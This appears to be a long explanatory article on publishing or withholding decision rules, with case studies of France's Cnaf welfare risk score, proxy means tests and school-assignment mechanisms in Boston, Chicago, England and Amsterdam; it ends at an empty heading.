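# Publishing or Withholding Decision Rules: Gaming, Secrecy and Legitimacy

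## What it means to disclose a decision rule

A decision rule is a procedure that turns information about people or systems into an outcome, such as a school place, a benefit or a score. Schools, welfare offices, tax authorities, banks and organisations that test AI models all run such rules. Whoever runs a rule (the decision-maker) must decide how much of it to show to the people, companies or models being judged (the decision subjects). Subjects who know the rule can change their answers or behaviour to suit it, sometimes in ways that defeat its purpose, but without knowing it they have trouble noticing when it goes wrong.

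Welfare offices that pay cash to poor households but have no reliable record of what they earn often use a proxy means test, a formula that estimates how well off a household is from things an official can see or ask about. The World Bank volume *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* contains a sample questionnaire with the scoring weights beside the answers. Piped water inside the dwelling adds 0.4471 to the household's predicted welfare, electric or solar lighting adds 0.1178, cooking with gas adds 0.5607, and cooking with firewood adds nothing. A household with a higher total appears better off and has a weaker claim. The office has to decide whether to print the weights on the form that applicants fill in.

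If the office prints the weights, a family with piped water, electric light and a gas stove can work out that its three answers add up to 1.1256, and that writing "firewood" under cooking fuel would cut the sum by half. Without the weights, a family that the office wrongly recorded as owning a gas stove may never learn how much the error changed its score.

France's family benefits agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf), changed its position on disclosure within about two years. Each month the agency computes a risk score for every household it pays. The score ranks households by the chance that the agency has overpaid them, and inspectors use the ranking to choose some of the files they check. It does not determine eligibility. Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) reports 166,000 checks chosen this way in 2024, under 1% of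 all checks but nearly half of those that inspectors made in person. In 2023 the deputy Saintoul, in *Contrôle des ayants droits de la CNAF*, asked the government for the code and a full list of the variables. The government answered that the agency had to be careful, because ill-intentioned people could use the details to find ways round the checks. In January 2026 the agency published the code of a new version online, along with the variables, their weights and how they combine, according to Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026).

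### The parts of a rule

"Publishing the rule" can mean several things. *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) treats disclosure as a series of choices about what to reveal, when and to whom.

A decision-maker can disclose only the aim of its rule. Cnaf's score is meant to identify households with an overpayment of at least €600 that has lasted at least six months, a description that fitted 18% of files in the agency's random sample. Disclosing this aim doesn't tell claimants how to lower their scores, but critics need to know it before they can dispute Cnaf's reasons for choosing it. The score targets overpayments and leaves out underpayments. Cnaf defends this choice by estimating that 60% of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, against 10% of underpayments.

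The features are the facts that go into the formula, and the weights are how much each one counts. Cnaf's note lists 17 variables for periods before the state began filling in claimants' income declarations for them, and 11 for periods after. It gives the weights as odds ratios. A household that received more than €250 a month in *prime d'activité*, a top-up for low-paid workers, has a ratio of 2.7 in the first model. Other things equal, its odds of a large overpayment are 2.7 times those of a household that received none, which would turn a 10% chance into about 23%. A file that a guardian manages has a ratio of 0.3, because the guardian helps with the declarations. A claimant would learn much less from a list of features alone. Banks and credit bureaus often disclose only the list, according to *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019), and someone who does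 not know how the features combine will find it hard to tell which change would help.

Even the complete formula leaves out the cutoff, which is the lowest score, priority or lottery rank that still led to selection. A French household could calculate its own risk score from the published code, but it could not work out how far down the ranked list inspectors will get. Inspectors may also depart from the list, for instance to plan an efficient round of visits. In school admissions, a family may care much more about last year's cutoff at the school it wants than about the formula. That cutoff depends on who applied last year, so it is only a guide to this year's chances.

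Some rules contain a random draw, usually to choose between applicants who are otherwise ranked equally. The decision-maker can publish how it makes the draw, tell each applicant their number, or do both. Applicants who learn their number before applying can use it to estimate their chances, while those who learn it afterwards can only check whether the office honoured it. Cnaf also picks about 6,000 files a year at random for inspection, and a claimant gains nothing from knowing this because they cannot influence the draw.

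Error rates describe how the rule performs, not how it works. For the welfare office, they would be the share of poor households it turned away and the share of better-off households it paid, ideally broken down by group. Cofone and Strandburg think a decision-maker can publish these rates without any real risk of gaming, and they base their test for when to require further disclosure partly on them.

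Finally, a public body can disclose the reasons for one person's result. A French law of 2016 obliges public bodies to tell people when an algorithm has contributed to a decision about them. The deputy Forteza reminded the government of this law in *Transparence des algorithmes publics*, a question about Cnaf. Such a notice does not give the reasons for the decision. Under the arrangements that the government described in 2023, claimants could also ask for the data the agency held on them. A claimant could therefore know that a score existed and see the data behind it without knowing how the data produced the score.

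### Audiences and times

Cofone and Strandburg separate the audiences by what each would do with the information. Decision subjects can use it to get a better result, honestly or dishonestly. The public can use it to judge whether the decision-maker is doing the job well. Competitors matter mostly where a company makes money from the rule, since they could copy the design without paying to develop it. Auditors, regulators and courts can examine a formula on everyone else's behalf and keep the details confidential.

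The groups overlap. Applicants and competitors are also members of the public, so a formula on a public website reaches all of them. Two narrower arrangements are operational disclosure, which shows the criteria to the people or systems being judged, and audit disclosure, which shows them only to regulators, courts or independent checkers. An office can also tell individuals their own results while hiding the method. Americans can learn their credit scores, for example, although the scoring companies keep their formulas secret. By contrast, the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, keeps secret both its formula for selecting tax returns to audit and the score it gives each return.

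An applicant who learns the rule before a decision can act on it. One who learns it afterwards can check the result, complain or appeal, but can no longer change what went into the decision. If the decision-maker uses the same rule again, however, explaining one decision also gives applicants advance notice of the rule for the next. Cnaf's disclosure fell between the two cases. Its score covers the previous 24 months, so in January 2026 claimants could read the new formula before most of the checks it would trigger, but after most of the events it would count.

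An agency can also disclose one version of a rule while withholding another. La Quadrature du Net (2026), a digital rights association that is suing Cnaf, pointed out in a court filing that Cnaf published its new model on 15 January and five days later was still defending the secrecy of the version at issue in the case. La Quadrature du Net says Cnaf had earlier released code with almost all the variable names hidden.

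Some decision-makers disclose almost nothing at any stage. Human Rights Watch's *Jordan* (2023) criticises Takaful, a cash programme with World Bank funding that ranks Jordanian families by income and well-being. At the time, neither the bank nor the government had published the 57 indicators it used or their weights.

### Proxies, gaming and improvement

A proxy is a measurable feature that a decision-maker uses in place of the quality it cares about. The welfare office, for example, asks about stoves to judge whether a household is poor. If the office could observe poverty directly, a household could look poorer only by becoming poorer. Because the office relies on stoves, a household can change its answer about the stove without changing its income. This is gaming, and the weaker the connection between the proxy and the quality it stands for, the more scope there is for it.

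There is usually more than one gap. Cofone and Strandburg work through the example of a score that a parole board uses to predict reoffending:

- The data may misdescribe the prisoner, through a typing error or a guard's biased report.
- The formula turns the data into an estimated chance of rearrest, which may be too high or too low for this particular person.
- Rearrest itself stands in for what the board wants to know, which is whether the prisoner will commit a violent crime.

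A prisoner might exploit the first gap by falsifying a record, or the second by changing the behaviour that the formula counts. Prisoners cannot exploit the third, because the board's side chose rearrest as the outcome to predict and prisoners cannot change that choice.

Knowing that a rule relies on a loose proxy still doesn't help someone who cannot change the proxy, or who would lose more than they gain by changing it. If an employer prefers tall applicants for stocking shelves, a short applicant who learns this cannot become taller. Suppose the police treat plane tickets bought with cash at the last minute as a sign of drug smuggling. A smuggler who learns this can book two weeks ahead by credit card, but if the trade depends on short notice and on leaving no trail, doing so may hurt the trade more than avoiding suspicion helps it.

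People respond to a known rule in three main ways. The first is to misreport preferences. A family that wants a popular school may put a safer one at the top of its list because it expects to get neither otherwise. The proxy is the list, which the school authority takes as evidence of what the family wants. Economists call a rule strategy-proof when no one can gain by misreporting, whatever others do.

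The second response is to fake or alter features. An applicant who has a gas stove but writes "firewood" on the form is faking. One who puts the stove away and cooks over a fire until the inspector has visited is altering, and puts up with the smoke and trouble. Faking is easiest where the office relies on the applicant's word, and much harder where it gets the information from an employer or another agency. Outsiders cannot always tell a fake from an honest report. Under the new French system, claimants can correct the income figures the state has filled in for them. The system raises a claimant's risk score by a factor of 2.9 if they lower these figures on at least two declarations, by more than €150 a month on average and without verification. Some of these claimants will be hiding income, and others will be correcting an employer's mistake.

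The third kind of response is improvement, which raises the quality the decision-maker wants to reward. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a borrower who learns what goes into a credit score and starts paying debts on time. The motive is strategic, but the borrower has probably become a better risk. Improvement can leave the score unchanged. According to Cnaf's published table, households with a child over 19 are riskier partly because parents forget to declare the child's earnings. A parent who reads this and declares the earnings has done what the agency wants but still has a child over 19, so that factor in the score doesn't change.

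Writers disagree about what counts as gaming. The loosest usage covers any deliberate change to a proxy, including the borrower's. The legal scholars Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky, whom Cofone and Strandburg quote, count only behaviour that changes the algorithm's estimate without changing the characteristic being estimated, so under their definition the borrower is not gaming. Cofone and Strandburg narrow the term further, to socially undesirable behaviour that wins people "unwarranted positive outcomes". Their definition excludes improvement, as well as strategic responses that save someone from an unjustified refusal.

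The second exclusion is contentious, as Cofone and Strandburg admit. Suppose a family with no income owns a gas stove only because a relative left it behind. The family writes "firewood" and gets the benefit. On Bambauer and Zarsky's definition this is gaming, because the family changed its answer but not its circumstances. On Cofone and Strandburg's it corrects an error, because the family was poor and the formula would have wrongly refused it. Their definition also makes gaming harder to identify. Applying it requires knowing who deserved the benefit, and the office adopted a proxy because it could not observe that. Still, the narrower definition limits gaming to behaviour that wins a better outcome without the quality the rule exists to reward. This separates threats to the office's formula from threats to its purpose, which an office can easily confuse.

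### What each side fears

Decision-makers who favour secrecy mainly fear that disclosure will make their decisions worse. If enough applicants say they cook with firewood, the answer stops distinguishing poor households from others, and the office must either pay the wrong people or send someone to inspect kitchens. Tax authorities similarly argue that a taxpayer who knows which returns attract audits can cheat on the others. The effort people put into looking eligible is also a waste in itself.

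They also worry about fairness. A published formula is most useful to applicants who can follow the arithmetic or pay someone who can. If the budget is fixed, an honest household with a gas stove may lose its payment to a neighbour who lied about having one. Secrecy does not entirely remove this worry, because a formula leaked to a few people gives them a larger advantage than a published one would.

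Critics of secrecy fear that outsiders cannot find a rule's errors. Human Rights Watch did not have the indicators and weights for Takaful, Jordan's aid programme, so it had to rely on 70 interviews and could not assess the programme quantitatively. It did find one problem with how the programme measures household size, which affects a family's chance of aid. The programme pays only citizens, and a Jordanian woman who marries a foreigner cannot pass on her citizenship as a man can, so her household counts as smaller than it is. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the other indicators have similar faults.

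Favouritism is even harder to detect. An official who moves a friend up a list breaks the rule, but applicants who have never seen the rule cannot check the result against it. Secrecy may also lead people to reject a refusal they might have accepted with an explanation. La Quadrature du Net quotes a director in the French benefits system who defended the score as neutral because "no one can explain why a file is targeted". He meant this to be reassuring, but a household waiting for an inspector could easily object to the score for the same reason.

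Decision-makers may also cite the risk of gaming to protect themselves, a suspicion central to Cofone and Strandburg's account. An agency would give the same public reason whether it sincerely believed that publication would ruin its formula or wanted to hide how poor the formula already was.

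## Matching rules under which honest answers are safe

Under some rules, people gain nothing by misreporting, so a decision-maker can publish the rules in full without encouraging false answers. The best-known examples assign children to schools. Each family submits a ranked list of schools, and the school district ranks the children at each school by fixed priorities, such as having a sibling there or living within walking distance. A procedure then assigns places based on the lists and priorities. The district cannot observe which schools families actually want, and under some procedures a family can get a worse place by ranking schools honestly.

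### One market under two rules

Suppose three students apply to three schools with one seat each.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 wants | A | B | C |
| Student 2 wants | A | B | C |
| Student 3 wants | B | C | A |
| School A ranks | student 3 | student 1 | student 2 |
| School B ranks | student 1 | student 2 | student 3 |

School C's ranking makes no difference in what follows.

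Under the Boston mechanism, named after the city that used it until 2005, the district permanently assigns seats to first choices before considering second choices. In round one, students 1 and 2 apply to A, which admits student 1 because it ranks that student higher. Student 3 is the only applicant to B and gets in. In round two, student 2's second choice, B, has no seat left. In round three, student 2 gets C. The result is 1-A, 2-C, 3-B.

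By submitting an honest list, student 2 has lost B to student 3, although B ranks student 2 higher. If student 2 had put B first, B would have received both applications in round one and accepted student 2.

Deferred acceptance, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962, starts the same way, but the schools accept students only provisionally. A holds student 1 and rejects student 2, while B holds student 3. Student 2 then applies to B, which ranks student 2 higher and releases student 3. Student 3 applies to C, which has a free seat. Every student now has a place, so the matches become final, with student 1 at A, student 2 at B and student 3 at C.

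Economists call this result stable because no student would rather attend a school that has an empty seat or has admitted someone with lower priority there. The Boston result was not stable, since student 2 wanted B and had higher priority there than student 3.

### Why misreporting does not pay

Write *P*ᵢ for the true preferences of student *i*, *P*′ᵢ for any other list the student might submit, and *Q* for the lists of everyone else. Let *f*ᵢ be the place that the rule gives student *i*. The rule is strategy-proof if

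*f*ᵢ(*P*ᵢ, *Q*) ≽ᵢ *f*ᵢ(*P*′ᵢ, *Q*)

for every student *i*, every *P*ᵢ, every *P*′ᵢ and every *Q*, where ≽ᵢ means "student *i* likes at least as much as". Because the condition holds for every *Q*, a family doesn't have to guess what other families will do. Even a family that somehow saw all the other lists could not use them to get a better place.

Deferred acceptance meets this condition, and the example suggests why. Rejection by A did not hurt student 2's chances at B, because B had not yet given its seat away and decided by its own priorities, regardless of where the student had ranked it. A student therefore loses nothing by trying for a favourite school first.

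A more careful argument uses what economists call a student's menu, the schools the student could get by submitting different lists, given everyone else's lists. The economist Peter Hammond showed in 1979 that a rule is strategy-proof exactly when an honest list always gets each student the best school on their menu. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, found a direct way to work out the menu for deferred acceptance. Their method leaves the student out and has the schools make offers to the remaining students. The menu is then every school that ranks the absent student above whoever it ended up with, or that has a seat left over.

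In the calculation for student 2, A offers its seat to student 3 and B offers its seat to student 1. C then offers its seat to student 3, who prefers C and drops A. A next offers its seat to student 1, who drops B for it, and B offers its seat to student 3, who drops C for it. A ends up with student 1, whom it ranks above student 2, so A is not on the menu. B ends up with student 3, whom it ranks below student 2, so B is on the menu. C is also on the menu because its seat is empty.

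This calculation did not use student 2's own list, so student 2 cannot change the menu by misreporting. Deferred acceptance then gives student 2 whichever of B and C is higher on the list, so an honest list gets student 2 the preferred one. Under the Boston mechanism, student 2 could also have obtained either B or C, but the honest list led to C. Proving that the two-step calculation always agrees with deferred acceptance is harder, and Gonczarowski and colleagues need much more mathematics to do it.

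The guarantee covers only preferences. A family that gives a false address to gain priority at a nearby school is faking a feature, which deferred acceptance does not prevent.

### Boston's reform

Boston used to tell parents in its school guide that they would have a better chance of their "first choice" if they considered less popular schools. A parents' group in the west of the city recommended either putting an undersubscribed school first or following a popular first choice with a "safe" second one. District staff still doubted that families were misreporting. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, who advised the district, recall in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (2006) that they asked staff to name the most popular elementary school, and staff named the Lyndon. Asked whether every nearby family ranked it first, the staff said of course not, because you could not get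 in without priority.

The records for 2001–02 support this. At the Lyndon, 151 applicants ranked the school first and only 45 ranked it second. First-choice applicants alone outnumbered the seats, so those 45 had no chance of getting in. Some of the drop could reflect families' true preferences, which the economists could not observe. But the gap between the numbers of first and second choices was widest at the most oversubscribed schools, as one would expect if parents were avoiding wasted choices.

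Other parents did not avoid them. Among elementary applicants, 391 listed two oversubscribed schools at the top and had no special priority at the first. Of these, 29% got none of the schools on their list. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues also found that, of 159 unassigned elementary applicants who had listed more than one school, 64% would have won a place at one of their listed schools by removing oversubscribed schools from the top. This calculation changes one family's list at a time. If all the families had changed their lists together, some would have taken places from others.

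In May 2005 the superintendent, Thomas Payzant, recommended a strategy-proof rule. He argued that it "levels the playing field" by reducing the harm to parents who strategise badly or not at all. The district also wanted lists that showed which schools were in demand. On 20 July the School Committee voted unanimously for deferred acceptance.

In *Leveling the Playing Field* (2008), Pathak and Sönmez examined Payzant's reasoning with a model of two kinds of family. Sincere families list their true preferences, and sophisticated families choose the best list given what everyone else submits. In equilibrium, meaning that no sophisticated family wants to change its list, the Boston mechanism assigns places as if sincere students had lower priority than sophisticated ones at every school except their own first choice.

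In the three-student market, suppose student 3 is sophisticated and the others are sincere. Student 3 moves ahead of student 2 at B and gets the seat. If student 2 also becomes sophisticated, student 2 lists B first and student 3 falls to C. Pathak and Sönmez prove a general version, assuming families settle on the equilibrium that students like best. A sincere student who learns to strategise does no worse, and already sophisticated students do no better. Sophisticated students also do at least as well under the Boston mechanism as under deferred acceptance, which may explain why the leader of the parents' group spoke against the reform. Some sincere students also lose from the reform, because the Boston mechanism had put them ahead of other sincere students who listed the same school lower.

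Later models make it less clear who wins. *Playing on a Level Field* (2018) considers large markets in which many students share the same priority, and finds many sincere and many sophisticated students among both the winners and the losers. *Multi-District School Choice* (2024) lets some families choose their district as well as their schools, and finds that a sophisticated student may then strictly prefer deferred acceptance. Payzant's argument can still hold, because it did not depend on every unsophisticated family getting a better school. A family that lists schools honestly under deferred acceptance loses nothing by lacking strategic skill.

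### Chicago, England and the limits on lists

Chicago dropped a version of the Boston mechanism in 2009, after about 14,000 applicants to nine selective high schools had submitted their lists. Officials had noticed that some high-scoring children would miss out because of how they had ordered their lists. A child who listed Northside first and didn't get in could find Whitney Young already full of applicants who had listed it first, some with lower scores. The district asked everyone for new lists. Under the new rule, it would take applicants in order of score and give each the highest school on their list that still had a seat.

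Two years earlier, England's School Admissions Code of 2007 had banned "first preference first" rules across more than 150 local authorities. These rules favour applicants for listing a school higher. The education secretary, Alan Johnson, complained that they forced many parents to play an "admissions game" with their children's future.

Pathak and Sönmez (2013), in *School Admissions Reform in Chicago and England*, write that, as far as they know, no economist prompted either reform. Officials plainly disliked manipulation, yet many of the new rules were still open to it because they limited how many schools applicants could list. Chicago accepted only four choices, and many English authorities allowed three to six.

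Limiting how many schools students can list gives some of them a reason to rank strategically, even under deferred acceptance. If the three students in the example could each list only one school, student 2 would lose A to student 1 and go unassigned, so student 2 would do better to list B. Chicago's letter advised applicants both to rank schools honestly and to identify schools where they had "a reasonable chance of acceptance". New York City, which adopted deferred acceptance in 2003, told students to rank their 12 choices by their true preferences. That was sound advice for anyone with no more than 12 acceptable schools, but the city offered more than 500 options, and 20 to 30% of students filled all 12 lines.

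Pathak and Sönmez compare imperfect rules by the situations in which someone can gain by misreporting. One rule is at least as manipulable as another if someone can gain under it in every situation where someone can gain under the other, and more manipulable if there are also situations where someone can gain only under the first. By this test, deferred acceptance with a limit of two or more choices is less manipulable than the Boston mechanism with the same limit, and raising the limit makes it less manipulable still. Chicago raised its limit from four choices to six in 2010. The test does not measure how many families could gain or by how much, so a district cannot use it to judge whether its limit is still doing serious harm.

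More than 80% of centralised systems for primary and secondary schools limit the number of choices applicants can list, according to a survey cited in *Credibility in School Choice* (Sirguiado and Xie, 2026). The Boston mechanism is still the most common rule at those levels.

### What deferred acceptance costs

Deferred acceptance can leave students with places they would rather swap. In a variant of the example, student 3 prefers B, then A, then C. The procedure begins as before, but after B rejects student 3, student 3 applies to A, which ranks student 3 top and releases student 1. Student 1 moves to B and displaces student 2, who ends at C. Student 1 now has B but prefers A, and student 3 has A but prefers B. If the district let them swap, student 2 could object that student 3 got B despite having lower priority there.

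Another strategy-proof rule, top trading cycles, does make the swap. Each student points to their favourite school and each school points to its top-ranked student. Student 3 points to B, B to student 1, student 1 to A, and A back to student 3. This completes a cycle, so students 1 and 3 get the schools they point to. The loss in this example therefore comes from insisting that nobody's priority be overridden, not from strategy-proofness alone. Boston considered top trading cycles and rejected it. Payzant thought some priorities, such as those for siblings, should not be traded away. He also thought the trading would be harder to explain and might leave parents believing they still had to game the system.

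The case for the Boston mechanism rests partly on how many families get their first choice. When Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues ran the three rules on Boston's elementary school lists, the Boston mechanism gave 77.9% of students their first listed choice, top trading cycles 74.1% and deferred acceptance 73.7%. But families had written those lists for the Boston mechanism, and a parent who listed a safe school first and got it counts as a success. In some theoretical examples, families also do better on average under the Boston mechanism even after everyone strategises. Pathak and Sönmez accept these examples but consider the result fragile because it depends on the details of the market. Some cities have judged the trade-off differently. *Modeling Strategic Risk in School Choice*, by Tasnim, Verhagen and colleagues, reports that Amsterdam gave up a strategy-proof lottery in 2019 after complaints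 about low-ranked placements.

### People who misreport anyway

A strategy-proof rule makes honesty safe, but people may not know this or may not believe it. Israel's match for graduate programmes in psychology, which began in 2014, provides unusually direct evidence. Researchers usually cannot tell whether a list is false or reflects unusual preferences. In this match, applicants rank combinations of programme and terms, so the same programme can appear with funding and without it, and it is hard to think of a sincere reason for ranking the unfunded place higher. In *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer report that applicants often did so, although the organisers had stressed in several ways that honest lists were safe.

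American medical students apply for hospital training posts through a rule that is also strategy-proof for applicants. In *Misunderstanding the Match*, Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues (2020) surveyed third-year students at one medical school. Of the 140 who responded, 88 (63%) said that how competitive they thought they were would influence their ranking at least a moderate amount. It should not influence a list meant to record only what they want. But the students were predicting their behaviour, and some influences on a list are legitimate. Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues (2021) agreed in *Response to "Misunderstanding the Match"* that a student may reasonably move a programme up after it expresses strong interest, since an employer's enthusiasm can be part of what makes a job attractive.

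Seattle used a strategy-proof rule for years, though hardly anyone seems to have understood it. According to Pathak and Sönmez, the district switched from the Boston mechanism to deferred acceptance in 1999, under an amendment named after two school board members. The board's president, asked under oath to explain the amendment, tried and ended by asking whether it was "clear as mud". In 2007 a parent obtained the computer code and confirmed what the rule was. The district later returned to the Boston mechanism. One board member suggested that families who played it safe would choose schools closer to home, which would save on transport.

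### Making the honesty property visible

Families might not see that honesty is safe, because seeing it takes difficult reasoning. In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard, called obvious strategy-proofness. A rule meets it if, at the first point where a person could depart from honest play, the worst result honesty could still lead to is at least as good as the best result of departing. The person then doesn't need to think through what others might do.

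A rule that calls students up one at a time to choose from the remaining seats is obviously strategy-proof, because a student who chooses their favourite is certain to get it. Deferred acceptance with sealed lists is not obviously strategy-proof, because student 2 could get C by listing honestly, if student 1 wants B and student 3 wants A, and could get B by listing it first, if nobody else wants it. Honesty does at least as well in any single situation, but student 2 has to check the situations one by one to see this. Collecting the choices step by step does not solve the problem. Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved in 2018 that, except under unusual priorities, no procedure that produces the results of deferred acceptance is obviously strategy-proof.

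The district can still keep the rule and describe it differently. In *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024) gave each of 542 people one of five descriptions of the same rule. Participants then played ten rounds for money against three computerised players and took an 18-question test on whether honest ranking was safe. Those given the short menu description were told only that the other players' rankings determined which prizes they could get, and that they would receive whichever of those prizes they had ranked highest.

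| Description | Average test score | Honest rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no information | 54% | 48% |
| Full procedure, traditional version | 56% | 56% |
| Full procedure, menu version | 58% | 50% |
| Textbook statement that honesty is safe | 62% | 53% |
| Short menu description | 71% | 59% |

Of the people who learned the traditional procedure, 76% worked out a complete assignment correctly at the first attempt. Yet as a group they scored barely higher on the honesty test than people who had learned almost nothing. A district that publishes its full algorithm may therefore fail to teach most families the one fact they need when filling in the form, which is that honest answers are safe.

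Participants given the short menu description scored better on the test, but its effect on behaviour was modest, and about four in ten rankings were still not honest. Participants who scored above roughly 75 to 80% on the test ranked honestly most of the time, while those who scored lower did so in about half of their rounds. Better understanding may have caused the honest ranking, or the same people may have been good at both.

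A family that reads only a short description of its own menu cannot see how the district makes everyone's places fit together, which the traditional description makes clear. It must also take the district's word that the menu depends only on other people's lists. Gonczarowski and colleagues suggest giving families a full description with a short summary of why honesty is safe, but even the full description leaves open whether families could detect a district breaking its own rule.

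## What happens when families learn their admission chances

Families who rank schools usually have some idea of where their child could get in, from last year's results, other parents or the school authority. Under a strategy-proof rule, this knowledge should not change the order of their list, although it may change which schools they visit and how many they include. Under other rules, families can also use it to decide how to misstate their preferences. Amsterdam has used several rules to assign secondary school places in little more than a decade, and its school boards eventually responded to gaming by publishing less.

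### One application per child

Until 2014, each child leaving primary school in Amsterdam applied to a single secondary school. Schools with too many applicants selected by priority and lottery. Rejected children could then apply only to schools that still had places. In *Naar een bestendig plaatsingssysteem voor VO scholen in Amsterdam*, Van der Klaauw and Oosterbeek (2020), economists whom the school boards asked for advice, describe this system as a variant of the Boston mechanism. Schools that nearly filled up in the first round often stayed out of the second, so some places at fairly popular schools went unused.

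Families had to guess their chances before they applied. A survey in *Schoolkeuze Voorgezet Onderwijs in Amsterdam* (2014), a simulation study from the system's last year, indicated that some pupils were avoiding their favourite school for fear of losing its lottery. Guessing well was difficult because, as van der Klaauw and Oosterbeek point out, a family needed to know how many others would apply to each school and what would still be available if its first attempt failed.

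In *The Performance of School Assignment Mechanisms in Practice*, De Haan, Gautier and colleagues (2023) used Amsterdam surveys and administrative records to measure how much pupils lose by guessing wrong. They found that pupils would be better off on average under deferred acceptance, because they made strategic mistakes under the Boston mechanism. Switching to deferred acceptance would bring more than 90% of the gain that pupils could have had by strategising optimally under the Boston mechanism. Disadvantaged and lower-ability pupils would benefit most from the switch.

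### The dispute over lottery numbers

Amsterdam switched to deferred acceptance in 2015. Most applicants to a school had equal priority, so the order in which it admitted them depended largely on a lottery. In the first year, each pupil drew a separate lottery number for every school.

Suppose one pupil wants the Barlaeus and another wants the Vossius, two of the city's academically selective *gymnasia*. If the first draws a bad lottery number at the Barlaeus and a good one at the Vossius, and the second draws the reverse, each can end up at the school the other wanted. In 2015 parents went to court for the right to swap their children's places.

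Swapping would have helped such pairs, but van der Klaauw and Oosterbeek argue that the ban was essential. If families could trade afterwards, a pupil who missed their first choice would want a place at the most sought-after school available, whether or not they liked it, because it would be worth more in a trade. Families would have a reason to rank popular schools above ones they preferred.

In 2016 the boards instead gave each pupil one number for all schools. Among pupils advised to take the pre-university track, the share who got their first choice rose from 62.9% to 81.5%, though the shortage of places at popular schools had hardly changed. The share who got one of their top three fell from 92.3% to 91.0%. A pupil with a bad number now ranked low at every school, and some got a school very low on their list or one they had not listed.

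The boards changed another rule in the same year, which may also have raised the first-choice figure. Children from Montessori and Dalton primary schools had priority at secondary schools of the same type, and from 2016 this priority counted only if they listed the school first. A Montessori pupil who preferred the popular St. Nicolaaslyceum therefore already had a reason not to list it first, because doing so meant risking the lottery there and giving up a nearly certain place at a Montessori school.

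The boards abolished this priority in 2024, and families' lists changed. According to *Loting en Matching 2024*, the annual report of the school boards' association, OSVO (Spruijt, 2024), pupils using the priority made up 35% of first choices at schools of these types in 2023. In 2024, pupils from the matching primary schools made up only 15%. Some of the 2023 pupils had probably listed a safe school ahead of one they preferred. In 2024, others may have dropped a school they still wanted because their chances there had fallen. At the Metis Montessori Lyceum, the success rate of Montessori pupils who listed it first fell from 97% to 40%.

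### How the placement guarantee rewards false lists

The boards introduced a guarantee to prevent very low placements. Tasnim and colleagues date it to 2019, but van der Klaauw and Oosterbeek twice give the year as 2018. Van der Klaauw and Oosterbeek are the better authority because they were advising the boards on this system in 2020. Pupils qualify by listing at least four, six or twelve schools, depending on their level. If every school on a pupil's list is full, the boards promise the pupil a place at one of them, and each school may have to increase its capacity by up to 4%.

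The weakness of the guarantee is that it helps only pupils whom the main round has left without a place. Take a pupil who must list twelve schools. She likes seven popular ones and would accept an eighth that usually has room. If her lottery number is bad, the two lists she might submit lead to different results:

1. On her honest list, the first seven schools are full and the eighth has a seat. She gets that seat, so the guarantee doesn't apply to her.
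2. On a padded list, she keeps the first seven in their true order but fills the last five lines with the most oversubscribed schools she has not yet listed. All twelve are full when her turn comes, and the main round leaves her unplaced.
3. The schools now open their extra places. A school with 150 places adds six, and only unplaced pupils can compete for them, in order of lottery number.
4. Far fewer pupils are now ahead of her, so she has a chance at one of her real favourites.

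Padding makes no difference to a pupil with a good number, because the match never reaches the bottom of her list. But a pupil with a bad number gives up the eighth school for an uncertain place elsewhere, possibly at a popular school she added but doesn't want. If the extra places run out, the school boards negotiate over the remaining pupils. If no school on a pupil's list will take her, OSVO's board decides on a final offer.

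OSVO's *Procesomschrijving Centrale Loting en Matching Amsterdam*, the official procedure for 2025, acknowledges that under the guarantee, a pupil with a bad lottery number can get a higher choice than a pupil with a better number whom the algorithm placed directly. A careful reader can see from that clause why being unplaced might be an advantage.

Families used the strategy, according to van der Klaauw and Oosterbeek, who found that they placed oversubscribed schools near the bottom of their lists slightly more often in 2020. A few schools also declared slightly less capacity that year, so that the additional 4% would bring them back to their normal size. This left fewer places for the main round.

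Few pupils are involved. Of the 7,676 who took part in 2024, 132 (1.7%) had no place after the main round. The extra capacity provided places for 121 of them, and the boards placed the other 11 by hand. Spruijt does not separate those who had padded their lists from those who were unlucky. In the end, 118 pupils had a place at their eighth choice or lower, so not many more would have had reason to wish they had padded their lists.

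In 2024 the boards also used leftover extra places to improve the worst results, beginning with pupils at their twelfth choice. Eighteen pupils moved up from their twelfth choice to an average of 3.6, while nine moved from their tenth to an average of only 7.6. This gives honest pupils some of the benefit of padding, although the extra places are used for the guarantee first. It may also tempt families to fill the middle of their lists with popular schools and put their safe school twelfth, because they would then be considered for an improvement before an honest family that lists its safe school eighth.

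### What Amsterdam stopped publishing

The boards did little to publicise that the guarantee had made the system open to manipulation, and parents learned of it from one another. As Tasnim and colleagues recount, the boards then stopped publishing the anonymised preference lists and school lottery cutoffs that parents had used to estimate their chances. The boards hoped greater uncertainty would discourage manipulation.

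However, a family that wants to pad its list only needs to know which schools are certain to be full, not their cutoffs, and this was easy to find out. As late as September 2024, Spruijt's report gave every school's capacity and number of first choices. The St. Nicolaaslyceum had 544 first choices for 224 places, and the Metis Montessori Lyceum had 394 for 162.

Cutoffs are more useful than counts of first choices to a family looking for a realistic alternative. In 2024 the Ignatiusgymnasium had 140 places and only 125 pupils listed it first, yet 17 of them did not get in. Pupils with better lottery numbers who had missed out elsewhere took places there as a lower choice. If the cutoff had been published, parents could have seen that the school was not a safe choice, and a rejected family could have checked its own result against it.

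Withholding cutoffs could still deter some gaming. Cutoffs help a family estimate how likely it is to need the bottom choices on its list, which may affect what it puts there, and a skilled parent could use full preference lists to simulate the whole match. But the boards withdrew information that many honest families could use, and anyone who had heard of the most basic strategy could still follow it.

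### What parents did when shown the odds

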